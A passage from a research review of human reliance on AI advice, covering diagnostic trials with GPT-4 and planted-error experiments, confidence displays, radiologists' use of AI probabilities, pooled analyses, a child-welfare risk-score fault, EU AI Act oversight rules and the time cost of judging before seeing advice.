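An AI that starts from a doctor's own list of diagnoses gives a weaker second opinion. It is less likely to identify a diagnosis she has missed. She may also take its agreement as confirmation, though agreement from a system that was given her answer adds little new evidence.

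A designer could prevent the leak by having the software send the case to the model, save its analysis, and only then add the doctor's answers. Everett and colleagues relied on a written instruction, which the model did not reliably follow. The model also left out the combined table in 10% of second-opinion cases. Their trial therefore compares the two orders only as this system carried them out, and part of any advantage for the first opinion may come from more independent analysis by the AI.

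Another difference was that the combined table appeared straight after the AI's analysis in the second-opinion group but was optional in the first-opinion group. A third of the second-opinion physicians wrote nothing to the AI beyond the required text, compared with 11% of the others.

Everett and colleagues argue that physicians gained from their system because of its design. In the earlier GPT-4 trial that Sánchez reviews, which used the same cases and scoring, physicians with ordinary access to the model scored only two points higher than those without it. The model alone scored about the same in both trials, so a better model probably doesn't explain the larger gain in the later one. But 32% of participants in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later trial, so more practice with chatbots could explain some of the gain.

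### What wrong advice does to a doctor's score

Neither version of the GPT-4 system was built to make mistakes, so Everett and colleagues' results provide little evidence of how well doctors catch them. A trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested this by planting errors. Its 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. One group received recommendations without errors, while the other received recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases.

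The physicians scored 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% when half of the recommendations contained errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Their leading diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases when the recommendations included errors, down from 90.5%.

These averages cover all six cases, including the three whose recommendations were the same for both groups. If the errors had no effect on those three cases, they lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted the model. If the errors had no effect on participants who never consulted it, the average loss on the three altered cases would be about 40 points among those who did.

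The researchers attribute the difference to automation bias, but the comparison can't establish that. Suppose a physician would score 70% on a hard case without an AI and 90% with good advice. If she recognizes bad advice and ignores it, she still scores 70%. Her scores with good and bad advice then differ by 20 points, even though the bad advice did no harm and she showed no bias. The difference includes both the benefit of good advice and any harm from bad advice, and only a third group that received no recommendations could separate them. Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment also had no such group.

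Even a fall below the unaided score would not necessarily show automation bias, because a physician might have weighed all the evidence and still lacked the knowledge to find the error. With about 12 minutes per case, she might also have reasonably decided that checking was not worth the time. The trial does show that errors in a language model's advice can lower trained doctors' scores compared with error-free advice from the same model, even when consulting it is optional. Sánchez found no study that had directly tested whether fluent language models cause more automation bias than older systems.

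### A traffic light from three language models

The same group then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a preprint. They randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations with or without a confidence display. There were again six cases, three with deliberate, clinically significant errors, and physicians could again decide whether to consult the advice.

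The display had two parts. The first was a notice of how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests. The second was a rating of the recommendation for the case at hand, shown as a number and a coloured light. Three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, each rated the recommendation, and the display used their average. According to the trial's registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, the colours had these meanings:

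| Light | Average confidence of the three models |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests |
| Orange | Above that accuracy but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

Averaging was meant to reduce the effect of any one model's poor calibration. The criteria for green were deliberately strict, and even a green display kept a standard warning about AI mistakes.

Physicians who saw the confidence display scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups saw the same recommendations, so better advice in one group did not distort the comparison, as it did in the 2025 trial. This is the most direct evidence so far that a confidence display can improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the interval includes both trivial and large gains.

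The trial cannot show which part of the display helped, because one group saw both the notice and the light and the other saw neither. The notice could only change how sceptical a doctor was in general, while the light could show her which recommendation to doubt. To separate their effects, the researchers would have needed two more groups, one shown only the notice and one shown only the light. If only the light helped, the notice could be dropped, and if only the notice helped, there would be no need to run three models on every recommendation.

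It is also unclear how the gain was divided between right and wrong advice. The abstract reports one score averaged over all six cases. Since three recommendations were right and three were wrong, quite different effects would produce the same average:

| Change when the advice is wrong | Change when the advice is right | Average change if half the advice is wrong | Average change if a tenth is wrong |
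|---|---|---|---|
| +7.6 points | +7.6 points | +7.6 points | +7.6 points |
| +15.2 points | none | +7.6 points | +1.5 points |
| +20.2 points | −5 points | +7.6 points | −2.5 points |

In the last row, the display makes doctors suspicious of good recommendations as well as bad ones. This raises scores when half of the recommendations are bad, because the break-even ratio is then only 1. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the ratio is 9, and the same display would lower scores. The registry entry lists a planned comparison of the display's effect under different colours, which would help show which row is closest to the truth.

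The planted errors may also have been easier for the rating models to catch than errors in ordinary use, because GPT-5.1 was partly checking for mistakes it had not made itself. A model is more likely to rate a wrong answer highly when the mistake is its own, and other models may agree with it, as they sometimes did in Gor and colleagues' tournament. A fair test would use recommendations that the model itself had got wrong.

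It is unknown how much the errors in the second trial lowered physicians' performance, or what share of that loss the display recovered, because the trial had no group with error-free advice. The display's gain was about half of the 14 points lost to errors in the earlier trial, but the two trials used different models and different physicians.

### Radiologists and an AI's probabilities

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how experts use a probability given by an AI. They recruited 227 professional radiologists through companies that provide remote readings. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays of past patients on an interface like the one they use at work.

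The researchers showed radiologists X-rays alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI had learned from about 250,000 X-rays and estimated the probability of each possible condition. The clinical history included vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's reason for ordering the scan, none of which the AI had.

Radiologists are expensive to recruit, so every participant worked under all four experimental conditions. In one version of the experiment, each radiologist read every patient's case four times, once under each condition, with at least two weeks between readings to make her less likely to remember it. This gave the researchers her judgment of the same X-ray with and without the AI. They measured accuracy against the combined assessments of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of the medical conditions in question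 have no definitive test.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, and the radiologists did move their estimates towards its probabilities. Yet on average, seeing the probabilities did not make them more accurate. Clinical history did. The lack of an average effect concealed gains and losses:

- The AI's probabilities helped when the AI was highly confident and did harm when it was uncertain.
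- They helped when the radiologist was uncertain and did harm when she was confident.

A radiologist who combined information correctly could not lose accuracy on average by seeing more of it, because she could ignore what was useless. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for mistakes in how the participants changed their minds. Two mistakes together explained the data best. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight ("automation neglect") and treated them as independent of their own evidence ("signal dependence neglect").

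### Two mistakes in combining evidence

Probability theory gives a simple rule for new evidence. Let *O* be the radiologist's odds that a condition is present before she sees the AI's prediction, and let *L* be the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable that prediction is if the condition is present than if it is absent. Her new odds should be

*O* × *L*.

Giving the AI too little weight amounts to using *O* × *L*^*w*, with *w* between 0 and 1. Suppose half the patients in a group have a condition. A radiologist puts one patient's chance of having it at 70%, and an AI with separate evidence puts it at 20%. Her odds, *O*, are 7 to 3, and *L* is 0.25, so the correct probability is about 37%. If she gives the AI half its proper weight (*w* = 0.5), she ends at about 54%. She still calls the condition present, so she misses a chance to correct herself but does no worse than she would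 have without the AI.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that if underweighting the AI is a person's only mistake, the AI's help can only improve diagnosis. Such a person adjusts her judgment in the right direction, but by too little. If the adjustment is still enough to change her decision, giving the evidence its full weight would have changed it too.

Ignoring dependence is more dangerous. The radiologist and the AI both use the same X-ray, so her own estimate already reflects some of the information in the AI's prediction. The correct *L* therefore compares how probable the AI's prediction is in patients with and without the condition, *given what she has already seen*. If the AI has only detected the shadow that she also noticed, *L* is 1 and she should not change her estimate.

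Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 40%. The AI, using the same shadow, puts it at 30%. If the AI's prediction adds no new information, she should stay at 40%. But if she treats it as new evidence, she will reason that the AI has raised the chance from 10% to 30%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio *L* of about 3.9. Applying that to her own estimate raises it to 72%, even though the AI's estimate was lower than hers. If she gives the AI only half weight, her estimate still rises to 57%, and she now thinks the patient probably has the condition.

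Whether 57% should lead to a diagnosis depends on how harmful each error is. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, a radiologist calls a condition present when the odds she gives it exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is a probability of 50%, and double-counting the shadow has changed her decision. If a miss is four times as harmful, the threshold is 20%, and she would have reported the condition anyway.

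The participants gave the AI too little weight on average, yet in some cases its predictions still led them to worse answers. Telling them to trust the AI more would correct the first error but could make the second worse. A calibrated probability doesn't prevent the second error either, because it doesn't show how much of the AI's evidence the reader already has. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's multicalibrated scores are meant to solve this problem, but neither their card game nor this experiment tested the scores with doctors.

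### Assigning each case to a doctor or an AI

If radiologists can't combine an AI's predictions with their own evidence, a hospital might do better by giving each case to either a radiologist or the AI. Agarwal and colleagues used the AI's prediction for each case to calculate whether it should go to a radiologist alone, a radiologist with the AI, or the AI alone. They weighed accuracy against the cost of a radiologist's time and repeated the calculation for a range of values that a hospital might put on an accurate diagnosis. In the best arrangement, most cases went to a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few went to a radiologist with AI help.

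A hypothetical set of 100 scans shows how this can happen. The AI is confident about 60 of them and unsure about 40. As in the experiment, seeing its predictions helps the radiologist on the first group and harms her on the second:

| | Right on 60 scans where the AI is confident | Right on 40 scans where the AI is unsure | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 57 | 26 | 83 |
| Radiologist alone | 54 | 32 | 86 |
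| Radiologist with AI | 56 | 29 | 85 |
| AI for the first group, radiologist alone for the second | 57 | 32 | 89 |
| Radiologist who combines the evidence correctly | 58 | 34 | 92 |

Dividing the scans beats every arrangement in which one reader handles them all, except the one with a radiologist who makes no mistakes in combining evidence. It also leaves the radiologist with only 40 scans to read. The last row is why Agarwal and colleagues make their recommendation conditional. They find that many more cases should go to radiologists with AI help if radiologists could learn to combine the evidence correctly, and they suggest training as a possible way to achieve this. One of them, Pranav Rajpurkar, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since argued for a "division of labor" between radiologists and AI, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division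 of labor’*.

Everett and colleagues found that physicians did better with an AI than with conventional resources, which is a reason not to apply the recommendation to all of medicine. Their system gave reasons and criticised the physicians' answers, while the radiologists saw only probabilities. The reasons may have helped because a reader who sees them can notice when the AI is relying on a finding she has already counted, but neither trial compared reasons with probabilities. The AI also performed much better than the physicians, so almost any use of its advice would have improved their results.

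There are also practical objections. Agarwal and colleagues note that the AI tools American regulators have approved for clinical decisions usually support a doctor rather than act alone. They measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five radiologists, so a participant who spotted something most of the five had missed would lose credit for it. The AI also reads its share of the scans without the clinical history that made the radiologists more accurate.

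Dividing cases between AI and doctors also depends on the AI's confidence remaining reliable. If a new scanner caused the AI to give wrong answers with high confidence, those mistakes would reach patients without a doctor seeing the scans. Schlicker and colleagues' results suggest that a doctor who looked at each verdict might not notice the mistakes either. A hospital could have radiologists read a random sample of the scans the AI reads alone, without seeing its verdicts, and compare the answers every month.

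## Pooled analyses and systems in use

Most experiments on reliance test one task on at most a few hundred people, so they can easily miss a small benefit or find one that doesn't carry over to other tasks. Pooling many experiments helps with both problems, and studies of systems in use show whether people behave the same way at work. So far, neither kind of study has established whether confidence displays, cognitive forcing or outcome feedback improve decisions.

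### People and AI combined

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. About nine in ten results came from tasks in which people chose among options or gave a number, and the rest from tasks such as writing.

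The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points. Their statistical model also accounted for how results from the same experiment tend to be similar.

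| Experiments | Results | Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone (95% interval) | Person with AI, compared with the person alone (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | 0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) |
| Person stronger alone | 121 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) | 0.40 (0.25 to 0.54) |
| AI's confidence shown | 101 | −0.12 (−0.31 to 0.07) | 0.59 (0.47 to 0.71) |
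| AI's confidence not shown | 269 | −0.29 (−0.50 to −0.08) | 0.66 (0.52 to 0.81) |

On average, people with AI advice did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The 0.64 gain over unaided people may be too high, because smaller experiments tended to report larger gains, possibly because favourable results were more likely to be published. Results also varied far more than chance would explain, so these averages don't reliably predict how any particular system will perform.

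Complementary performance was common where people were stronger than the AI and rare where they were weaker. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust advice on it. They cite an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

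Part of the contrast may have a simpler cause, which is that a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Someone who ignored the advice would match the benchmark if she performed better than the AI and fall below it if she performed worse. Some gap would therefore appear even if people judged advice equally well in both situations.

### How to read the result on confidence

Human-AI teams came closer to complementary performance in experiments that displayed the AI's confidence than in experiments that didn't (−0.12 against −0.29), but the difference was not statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may wish to put less emphasis on confidence displays and explanations. That conclusion is stronger than the results support. If the two estimates were independent, the 95% interval for their difference would run from about −0.11 to 0.45,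 which is consistent with no benefit or a fairly large one.

A more basic limitation is that this is a moderator analysis, which compares the results of studies that have some feature with those of studies that don't. Nobody assigned the feature to studies at random, so the two groups can differ in other ways. Suppose confidence displays have no effect, but people working alone outperform the AI in seven of ten experiments with a display and in three of ten without one. Based on the average results for experiments where people were stronger and for those where the AI was stronger, the experiments with a display would show a *g* of 0.16 and the others −0.24. The display would seem to add 0.40. The opposite imbalance could hide a real benefit.

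The pooled figures are weak evidence of an imbalance of this kind. In experiments that showed the AI's confidence, the gain over the person alone was slightly smaller than in the other experiments (0.59 against 0.66), and the gain over the AI alone was slightly larger (0.37 against 0.26). Both differences would appear if the AI had less of a lead over people in those experiments. They are small enough to be chance, but they are a reason not to credit the display with the better result.

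The analysis also recorded whether people saw the AI's confidence, but not whether the figure was calibrated or what form it took, so an overconfident percentage and an accurate one counted as the same feature. A better pooled estimate would use only experiments that randomly assigned people to see a confidence score or not, as Zhang and colleagues did with income predictions. It would compare the two groups within each experiment, then average the differences across experiments.

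### Later reviews

The preprint *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI with almost entirely new studies. AI agents searched for papers, selected those that qualified and extracted the numbers, and they will repeat the process as new studies appear. The first release covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison.

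Newer studies show a similar pattern, so the 2024 finding is less likely to be specific to older AI systems. However, the automated method needs more checking. The researchers themselves reviewed samples of 30 papers at each stage, and an agent built on another developer's model agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading.

In the newer analysis, results on both benchmarks were better in experiments that divided the work between people and AI, which fits Agarwal and colleagues' proposal to divide X-rays between radiologists and an AI. Experiments with explanations showed larger gains over unaided people, whereas the difference was not significant in the 2024 analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory and did not correct for the number they made. The features they single out do not include confidence displays, forcing functions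 or outcome feedback.

The 2024 analysis also did not record whether people judged first or received feedback. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), which discusses the same body of experiments, argues for paying attention to what people learn. If learning matters that much, pooled analyses should record whether people received feedback. Comparisons based on feedback would need the same caution as those based on confidence, because researchers can give immediate feedback only on tasks with known answers, and those tasks may differ from others in other ways.

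Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Of these, 53 included explanations or displays of uncertainty. Such aids improved accuracy or made the AI's output easier to interpret in 38 studies. In 22, the effect depended on the format, and some formats added mental effort or led people to overestimate the AI's certainty. The two groups overlap, since they total more than 53.

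This is a count of studies rather than an estimate of an effect, and it groups confidence scores with highlighted images and similar past cases, so it can't show what a confidence score does by itself. Of the 57 studies that measured trust, only six used a measure that took account of whether people trusted the AI appropriately. Strong and colleagues also recommend that systems encourage clinicians to reason independently before they see the AI's advice, arguing that clinicians need to keep their skills and attention. The review does not compare this approach with showing the advice first.

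### Call screeners with wrong risk scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault had given workers wrong advice, something researchers couldn't ethically do on purpose. The workers decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016, a program gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from government records on the people involved. The score was based on predictions of whether a child would be placed outside the home and whether someone would report the family again. If the predicted risk of placement was high enough, the program labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

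Some of the program's database searches wrongly returned zeros, which made some scores too low or too high, though most were still right or nearly right. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and what the workers had done, using 11,802 reports from before and after the program was introduced.

The workers did use the program. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it arrived, but they chose different ones. Among reports with a recalculated score high enough for the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. They also departed from the score often, and more often when it was wrong:

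- Among reports shown with a score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with around 30% of the others.
- Among reports that should have had the mandatory label, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low.
- They investigated 66% of all reports shown with the mandatory label, but 57% of those that should not have had it.

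The workers compensated much better for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. They showed no clear sign of investigating overestimated cases less often, except among the highest scores. The 57% figure means they also followed most of the mistaken labels. That may have been deliberate caution, since an unnecessary investigation is usually less serious than a missed case of abuse. The approval rule also favored accepting the advice, because it made workers stop and justify rejecting it, whereas a forcing function makes people stop before accepting advice.

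Later decisions support the workers' judgment. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers later opened a case for more than half of the families whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the other families.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers' own information was a key reason for this. Workers heard the call, which the program had no access to, and they could open the government records, which were correct even where the program had misread them. They also had experience of making these decisions without a score. They could recognise cases in which they were the better judge, as the ideal rule for using a confidence score requires. Many participants in online experiments lack comparable information or experience.

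The study doesn't establish that workers noticed the wrong scores. Families with worrying histories may also be the subject of more worrying calls, so workers who paid little attention to the score would still have investigated more of the underestimated cases. The researchers suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if the program had displayed the information behind each score, though such a summary might also have discouraged them from opening the records. Some recalculated scores differed because the records changed after the call, for example when someone identified a different perpetrator, not because the program had made a mistake.

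There was also no comparison group without the records or the experience, so the importance of either is an inference. New workers who had only worked with the score might not have done as well.

### Lung-cancer diagnosis with and without AI

*Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments at a large teaching hospital in China. The experiments varied whether medical students with no experience of reading scans saw an AI's advice while learning to diagnose lung cancer, while practising, or both.

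In the first experiment, 336 students attended a one-hour lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten cases, then judged whether growths on 30 chest scans were cancerous. The AI outlined each growth, described its features and gave a probability of cancer. If a probability above 50% is counted as a diagnosis of cancer, the AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans.

| AI in the workshop | AI during diagnosis | Accuracy | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Overruled the AI when it was wrong |
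|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68% | – | – |
| No | Yes | 75% | 77% | 67% |
| Yes | No | 71% | – | – |
| Yes | Yes | 81% | 84% | 65% |

Students who had already seen the AI's output in the workshop followed more of its correct advice but not detectably more of its wrong advice. Many remedies for overreliance do not produce this difference. However, the result for wrong advice comes from only five scans, which may not be typical of the AI's mistakes. Even the best group was slightly less accurate than the AI alone, at 83%.

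Students who had the AI only during diagnosis were more accurate overall than students who never had it, because they raised fewer false alarms. However, they detected 9 percentage points fewer of the cancers. Students who had the AI at both stages detected about 5 points more of the cancers than those who never had it, though this gain was less certain.

A second experiment, with 240 other students, tested whether the benefit lasted after the advice stopped. Everyone judged the last 15 scans without AI. Students who had used it on the first 15 were right 88% of the time on these later scans, compared with 78% for students who had never had it and 82% for students whose workshop had included only the AI's outlines and probabilities. He and colleagues suggest that the students learned from the AI's mostly correct labels. If so, accurate advice may work as rough feedback for beginners, but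 beginners using an AI that often erred would learn its mistakes.

These experiments didn't test whether students should judge a scan before seeing the advice, and they can't show how experienced radiologists would respond. The scans came from patients whose diagnoses were already known, so the answers didn't affect anyone's treatment. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* tested the order in a scenario experiment with trainee teachers, and judging first helped mainly when the AI was wrong. The doctors studied by Schlicker and colleagues and the face-matchers studied by Kokje and colleagues showed no such benefit.

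Neither the child-welfare study nor the lung-cancer experiments field-tested a confidence display, a forcing function or outcome feedback. A field test would randomly assign the remedy to professionals during their ordinary work and follow what happened to the people they made decisions about. The medical trials of these remedies used written cases, recordings or past patients' scans. Studies of AI in routine care are scarce more generally. Only 11 of the 140 healthcare studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed focused on how organisations put an AI system into practice.

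### What laboratory studies leave out

Experimenters need enough wrong advice to measure how people respond to it, so they plant far more errors than a system in use should make. This lowers the break-even ratio, which makes remedies that increase scepticism look better than they would in use. The ratio was about 2.3 in Dratsch and colleagues' main set of mammograms, where the advice was wrong in 30% of cases, but it is 19 for an AI that is wrong in 5%.

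Frequent AI errors in experiments probably reduce measured overreliance. People who see the AI fail every few cases have a reason to stay alert, so they may catch a larger share of its errors than they would if it rarely failed. These experiments may therefore overestimate how many mistakes overreliance causes in total but underestimate how often people accept a given AI error.

Sessions are also short, often 20 to 50 cases. Because people learn slowly from outcomes, experiments probably underestimate what feedback could do over months. They may also underestimate the benefit of accurate confidence scores, because users need time to learn to read them. They may overestimate the damage from overconfident scores, which Li and Steyvers' participants learned to discount. Tiredness could make overreliance worse, and an hour's experiment leaves out most of the tiredness of a working day.

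Remedies that depend on interrupting people or catching their attention will probably weaken as people get used to them. Someone who has to record a first answer 24 times may think about each one, but a doctor who has to do it thousands of times may learn to type whatever is quickest. People are also more likely to notice a red warning in its first week than in its second year. Short experiments therefore probably overestimate the lasting effect of forcing functions and displays. They also give people little time to get used to an AI that is nearly always right, which is another reason they may underestimate overreliance.

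Experiments with low stakes may overestimate both overreliance and the benefit of making people think. A participant who loses a few cents for a wrong answer has little reason to check the advice, and Vasconcelos and colleagues found that larger payments reduced overreliance. Professionals who are accountable for mistakes may check more without any help. But work also brings time pressure. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which accountability reduced automation bias, and other research suggesting that time pressure increases reliance on automated advice. The net effect is hard to predict when staff are both accountable and rushed.

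Many online experiments recruit people who do small paid tasks. In the newer pooled analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that these workers gained less from AI than other participants did. Experiments that rely on them may underestimate how much AI advice helps professionals, although this comparison was also made across different studies.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of what the Act calls automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system, particularly when it makes recommendations to a human decision-maker.

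These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Article 14 does not require a confidence display, a forcing function or outcome feedback. Providers and the organisations that use their systems choose the measures, in proportion to the risk. Article 13 requires instructions for use to state a system's accuracy, but this is an overall figure, not a confidence display. The nearest thing to a forcing function is a rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone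 acts on it. The rule doesn't require them to make their own comparison before seeing the system's answer.

Making people aware of automation bias may not be enough to reduce it. In Li and colleagues' study, warnings about inaccurate confidence scores made most participants aware of the problem but did not significantly improve their decisions.

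## Costs in time, effort and acceptance

A confidence display takes only a glance to read, but requiring people to make their own judgment before they see the AI's advice takes time on every case, including the many in which the AI is right. Whether that time is worthwhile depends on how many errors it prevents and whether people follow the instructions.

### Judging first against the clock

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, measured both time and errors. Their participants chose medicines for sick aliens by applying rules to each alien's symptoms. The best medicine scored one point, a correct but inferior medicine scored half a point, and a wrong one scored nothing. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so its recommendations scored 0.70 on average.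 It also gave a short reason, which participants could check against the rules.

Some participants solved the puzzles without AI. Others saw the AI's advice alongside each puzzle, saw it only after making their own judgment, or were given one of these arrangements at random for each puzzle. To create time pressure, the researchers displayed two countdown clocks, one for the whole session and one for the recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. The second clock turned red when it ran out, but nothing else happened.

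In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, alternating between shifts with and without the clocks. Those who saw the advice immediately were faster than those who judged first, both with the clocks (39 seconds versus 56) and without them (48 versus 65). But people who had already worked a shift with the clocks kept their hurried habits in shifts without them, which made the two conditions harder to compare. The second experiment therefore gave 316 people a single 20-minute session, either with clocks throughout or with none.

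| | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No clocks** | | | |
| No AI | 66% | 86 | – |
| Advice with the puzzle | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| Judging first | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Mixture | 73% | 76 | 50% |
| **Clocks** | | | |
| No AI | 51% | 44 | – |
| Advice with the puzzle | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Judging first | 76% | 55 | 44% |
| Mixture | 73% | 54 | 44% |

Without clocks, the three groups with AI did not differ significantly on any measure. With clocks, people who judged first took 14 seconds longer than people who saw the advice at once. They also overrelied less, giving the AI's answer in 15 fewer of every 100 cases where it was wrong or inferior. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference in average score was not.

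People with plenty of time probably solved the puzzle themselves whether or not the AI's answer was on the screen, so making them judge first added little. Under time pressure, many seem to have used the advice as a shortcut. Judging first removes that shortcut, so people take longer but avoid some errors.

Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how else the time could be used. At the average speeds in the table, someone with 20 minutes would finish about 29 puzzles and score 22 points with immediate advice, compared with about 22 puzzles and 17 points when judging first. A department with a queue of patients might prefer immediate advice, while one that has a fixed list and fears mistakes might not. Physicians in the GPT-4 trial who diagnosed first took about a minute longer per case, though chance could explain that difference.

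Starting without AI can also lower the quality of the work when time is short. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to read seven documents about a polluted water supply and write an essay on whether the city should accept the polluter's offer. People had 10 or 30 minutes and could use a chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none. Essays earned points mainly for valid arguments and references to the documents. With 10 minutes, people averaged 3.8 points if they had the chatbot at the start, 3.5 if they had it throughout and 2.75 if they never had it. With 30 minutes, people who began without it tended to do better. The chatbot reported the documents accurately in the researchers' tests, so the experiment did not measure how well people resist wrong advice.

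### Minutes per error averted

If a remedy adds *t* seconds to every case and corrects a share *g* of the AI's errors, each error averted costs

*t* / ((1 − *a*)*g*)

seconds, where *a* is the AI's accuracy. Take a 30-second wait and a gain of 19 percentage points on the AI's errors, the figure for finding the carbohydrate source in the meal experiment:

| AI accuracy | Waiting per error averted |
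|---|---|
| 60% | 6.6 minutes |
| 75% | 10.5 minutes |
| 90% | 26 minutes |
| 95% | 53 minutes |

Fifty-three minutes of a radiologist's time may be well spent if it catches a cancer she would have missed, but it is far too long to spend catching a mislabelled product photograph. The time needed to catch each error rises as AI systems improve, because people wait just as long on each case but there are fewer errors to catch.

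These figures are only an illustration. The 19 points came from three designs combined, only one of which was the wait, and people would have spent some of the 30 seconds looking at the case anyway. More seriously, the calculation leaves out right advice that people reject because of the remedy. The meal experiment's results implied a loss of about 5 right answers for every 100 pieces of right advice. With that loss included, the net gain with a 75% accurate AI is one right answer per 100 cases, in exchange for 50 minutes of waiting. Above about 79% accuracy, there is no net gain.

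In the alien puzzles, people under time pressure spent about four extra minutes for each additional bad recommendation they resisted. The figure was this low because 40% of the recommendations were bad. If the AI had erred in 5% of cases, the same 14 extra seconds per puzzle and the same 15-point reduction in following bad recommendations would have meant 31 extra minutes for each additional one resisted.

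### Forcing only where a mistake is likely

Most of this waiting falls on cases where the AI is right, so an obvious economy is to interrupt people only where it is likely to be wrong. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, and a confidence score flags 10 of every 100 cases, which contain four of the five errors. With the meal experiment's estimated effects, the two policies compare like this:

| | Wait on all 100 cases | Wait on the 10 flagged cases |
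|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 50 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Wrong advice corrected | 0.95 cases | 0.76 cases |
| Right advice spoiled | 4.75 cases | 0.30 cases |
| Net change in right answers | −3.80 | +0.46 |

Requiring a first judgment only on flagged cases loses a fifth of the corrections but avoids nine-tenths of the waiting, and it turns a net loss into a small gain. These results depend on the AI's errors being flagged, and few would be if the AI made them with high confidence.

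The flag also ignores the user, who may be even less likely than the AI to get the flagged cases right. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, estimated both chances for each case, using the income-prediction task with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Their system estimated the person's chance in four steps:

1. She predicts 20 incomes without help.
2. The software fits a decision tree to her answers and displays it as if–then rules, which she can edit.
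3. For each new case, it finds the ten most similar past cases with known answers and applies her rules to them.
4. It counts how many the rules get right, giving more weight to closer matches.

If *r* is 1 when her rules get a past case right and 0 when they don't, and *d* is how far that case is from the new one, the past case contributes

*wr* + (1 − *w*)/2, where *w* = 2/(2 + *d*).

Her estimated chance is the average of the ten contributions. A right answer counts as 1 on an identical case, 0.75 on a case at a distance of 2, and barely more than 0.5 (chance level) on a very different case.

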